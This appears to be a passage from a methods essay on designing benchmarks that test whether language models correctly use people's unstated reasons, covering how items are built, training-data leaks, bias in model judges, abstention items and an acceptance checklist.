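Gu and colleagues deliberately left general knowledge unchanged. In their invented world, for example, universities with medical schools still train doctors. Nothing in that world contradicts what a model learned in training, so the test can measure the effect of missing knowledge but not of conflicting knowledge.

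### Building items for each kind of gap

For private facts and tastes, the builder can ask volunteers for real requests they have made and their reasons for making them. Several strangers then read each request and guess the missing premise. The fewer who guess correctly, the more unusual the reason. The volunteer decides the new cases, and decides some of them again a week later, because a system can't be expected to match someone who gives a different answer each time. Volunteers have to know which company's model will receive their reasons, who will store them, and whether anyone will publish them. Mira hasn't consented to anything, so the builder should change her name and any details that identify her. The test will still lack the reasons people most want to keep private, and volunteers who explain themselves for a study probably write more clearly than someone in a hurry.

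Test items about unpublished practices have to come from interviews at the workplace. A violin restorer might describe her glue mixture and decide what she would do with several damaged instruments, while a colleague from the same workshop decides independently. The test builder should search published sources for the practice before using it, since something a restorer considers a workshop secret may be in an old manual. Items that need experts are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, or nearly $4,000 per contract. Interview items also cover only practices that experts can put into words, at workplaces that let researchers in.

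To test with recent events, the builder can write decisions that depend on rulings, prices or rules that changed after the model's release. Some events should leave the old position unchanged, so that a model can't score well by assuming everything has changed. News reports mostly cover surprising events in large countries, so the items may not represent small local changes, such as a new postal deadline at one office. The items may also be unusable for the next model, which may have learned about the same events in training.

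In an invented domain, such as the rules of a guild that never existed, the test builder controls every fact and can make as many items as the test needs. To test whether a model lets stated facts override its expectations, the builder has to include rules that contradict those expectations. If the guild's most junior member speaks first, rather than the most senior, then "seat her by the door, because she speaks first" refers to an apprentice. However, the model's answers don't affect anyone, and a model may handle an obvious puzzle more carefully than an ordinary request. An invented guild also can't show how people leave things out when they talk about their own lives.

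### Leaks

A builder may think a model lacks background knowledge that it already has. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe how this happens in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, when researchers test predictions of events that have already happened. One version of GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its training cutoff and responded that it had no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When they wrote in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, the model gave the correct date, 15 November. They caution that it might have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.

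Tests made up of dated questions, such as LLMLagBench, can show roughly where a model's knowledge ends, but the safest limit is the model's release date, because its weights can't contain information about later events. This holds only if the developer hasn't added newer facts to the system prompt. Restricting a search by date is much less reliable. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the results were about American politics, although the date had little to do with politics until the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Search should therefore be off in the runs without background.

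The choice of questions can also give away the answers. If a question written in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth lived to be 100, and its answer is already known, that answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and 10% in another, had a similar flaw.

If test items have leaked into the training data, the test underestimates the system's ignorance. Suppose 20 of the 100 unusual items have leaked, and without background the system gets 90% of these right and 30% of the rest. Its overall score without background is then 42% instead of 30%, and the estimate of its ignorance falls from 60 points to 48.

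### Asking the model what it doesn't know

One way to check for leaks is to ask the model what it knows. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, wanted to test GPT-4o mini on false claims outside its knowledge. They first asked the model when each of 20 events had happened and what it knew about them, and kept the eight for which it reported no reliable knowledge. They then showed it 800 false claims about those eight events and asked on what basis it could judge each one. It reported no reliable basis for 398.

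One of the eight events was Project 2025, a plan for a conservative American administration. The study's list of true claims dates the project's founding to 2022, well before the model's cutoff of October 2023, so its training data may have included the project. The researchers acknowledge that both stages rely on the model's reports.

Another limit of the second stage is that a model could know about an event and still have no basis for judging a claim about it. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a later cutoff, January 2025, and should know about the events of 2024. It still reported no basis for 105 of the 240 false claims in the main test, almost as many as GPT-4o mini's 108. The researchers explain that GPT-4o had invented the claims and nobody had circulated them.

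This type of filter causes a further problem for goal explanations because it removes items where the model lacks the background but reports having it. If asked what a "quiet night" at a theatre means, a model would probably report that it knows, and the builder would drop the item. The test would then contain mostly gaps that the model reports, and it would undercount wrong guesses. It is safer to choose items by source and date, and to check the model's knowledge with questions whose answers can be checked.

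### Writers and judges with the model's prior

Language models wrote the preferences in PACT and inferred the generalised ones in RealPref. This is inexpensive, but a model asked for an unusual reason will probably write one to which it assigns a fairly high probability, which makes the unusual cells too easy. Machine-written questions may also contain shortcuts. Paleka and colleagues found that weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in a set generated from news reports.

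A model that grades the answers can make the opposite mistake and mark correct but unusual answers as wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models whether an answer to a question matched a reference answer. They then replaced the reference with a different answer, such as the wrong footballer, and told the models to grade by it anyway. On science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it often rejected answers that matched the new reference. Accuracy hardly changed when the replacement agreed with the model's prior, so the drop came from the conflict with that prior rather than from the replacement itself.

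When Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a judge, its accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points. *Task Matters* (2025) found that GPT-4o tended to rely on its own knowledge in a small check of 50 examples, and suggests that stronger models may do so more. But the evidence for this suggestion is GPT-5.2's results on tasks other than judging. The safest conclusion is that judges differ and each one needs testing.

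Even a small bias in the judge could account for the whole estimate of override in the four-cell test. Suppose a system really gets 95% of unusual items right when it has the background, and the judge rejects one in 20 of these correct answers. The measured score would be about 90%, so a system with no override would appear to have about 5 points of override.

The simplest remedy is to do without a judge. If the system has to accept or decline the dinner, code can compare its choice with the person's. For written answers, a model can classify which decision the answer contains without being given the correct one, and code can then make the comparison. People should check a sample from the unusual cells.

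### Items that no system should answer

A test also needs items where the right response is to stop. AbstentionBench has many, but Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, separates five kinds. She rewrote school mathematics problems so that they had no answer and gave them to four models. GPT-4o mini scored each response from 0, for a confident answer, to 1, for clearly pointing out the problem. These are the average scores, with an adaptation of each kind to goal explanations:

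| Kind of item | Scores of the four models | Adapted to an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 0.92–0.95 | Nothing shows whether the speaker wants to see Mira |
| Fabricated evidence | 0.78–0.90 | The reason cites a court ruling that doesn't exist |
| A value nobody can know yet | 0.36–0.74 | "Choose B, because of what the court decides next month" |
| An invented person or thing | 0.33–0.67 | The reason names a glue that nobody makes |
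| An impossible premise | 0.07–0.47 | "Wake me at five, so that I can catch the four o'clock train" |

Problems with missing information are the best fit for testing explanations. But the high scores on these problems probably overstate how well a system would handle explanations, because a missing number in a sum is easy to notice. Fabricated evidence can test whether a system believes claims it should check, and unknowable values suit reasons that depend on future events.

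Invented people and things need more care. Most names a model doesn't recognise in a personal request belong to real people, and a test that rewards the model for calling Mira fictional would encourage the type of denial seen after Maduro's capture. The model should ask about the name or look it up. Impossible premises are the least suitable, because an unusual but true reason can look impossible, so a test needs only a few of them, and these should be plain contradictions.

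The low scores for impossible premises may partly reflect the instructions, which asked every model for a final number. The results also come from one type of problem and one automated judge. Golsefid recommends checking a sample of the judge's scores against human scores.

### An acceptance checklist

The builder should set the limits before running the test. The numbers here are examples, and an assistant that spends money needs stricter limits than one that suggests films.

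1. People supplied the unusual reasons and decided the new cases before the system answered them. Any recent events happened after the model's release.
2. With the background supplied, the interval for the gap between ordinary and unusual reasons stays below 10 points. The invented system in the four-cell test would fail, because its interval reaches 13.
3. With the background missing, the system makes wrong guesses in at most 5% of decisions that are expensive or hard to undo.
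4. The system asks needless questions in at most 10% of the items where it has the background or where every reading leads to the same decision. A system that always asks makes no wrong guesses but fails here.
5. The system doesn't show misplaced deference when someone makes a false claim that it should check, such as an old postal rule or a forged judgment. This needs separate items, because every relevant note in the four cells is true and a system that believed everything could get full marks. If it accepts none of 59 independent false claims, its true rate of acceptance is probably below 5%.
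6. No participant receives the wrong decision in most of their own cases, even if the average is good.
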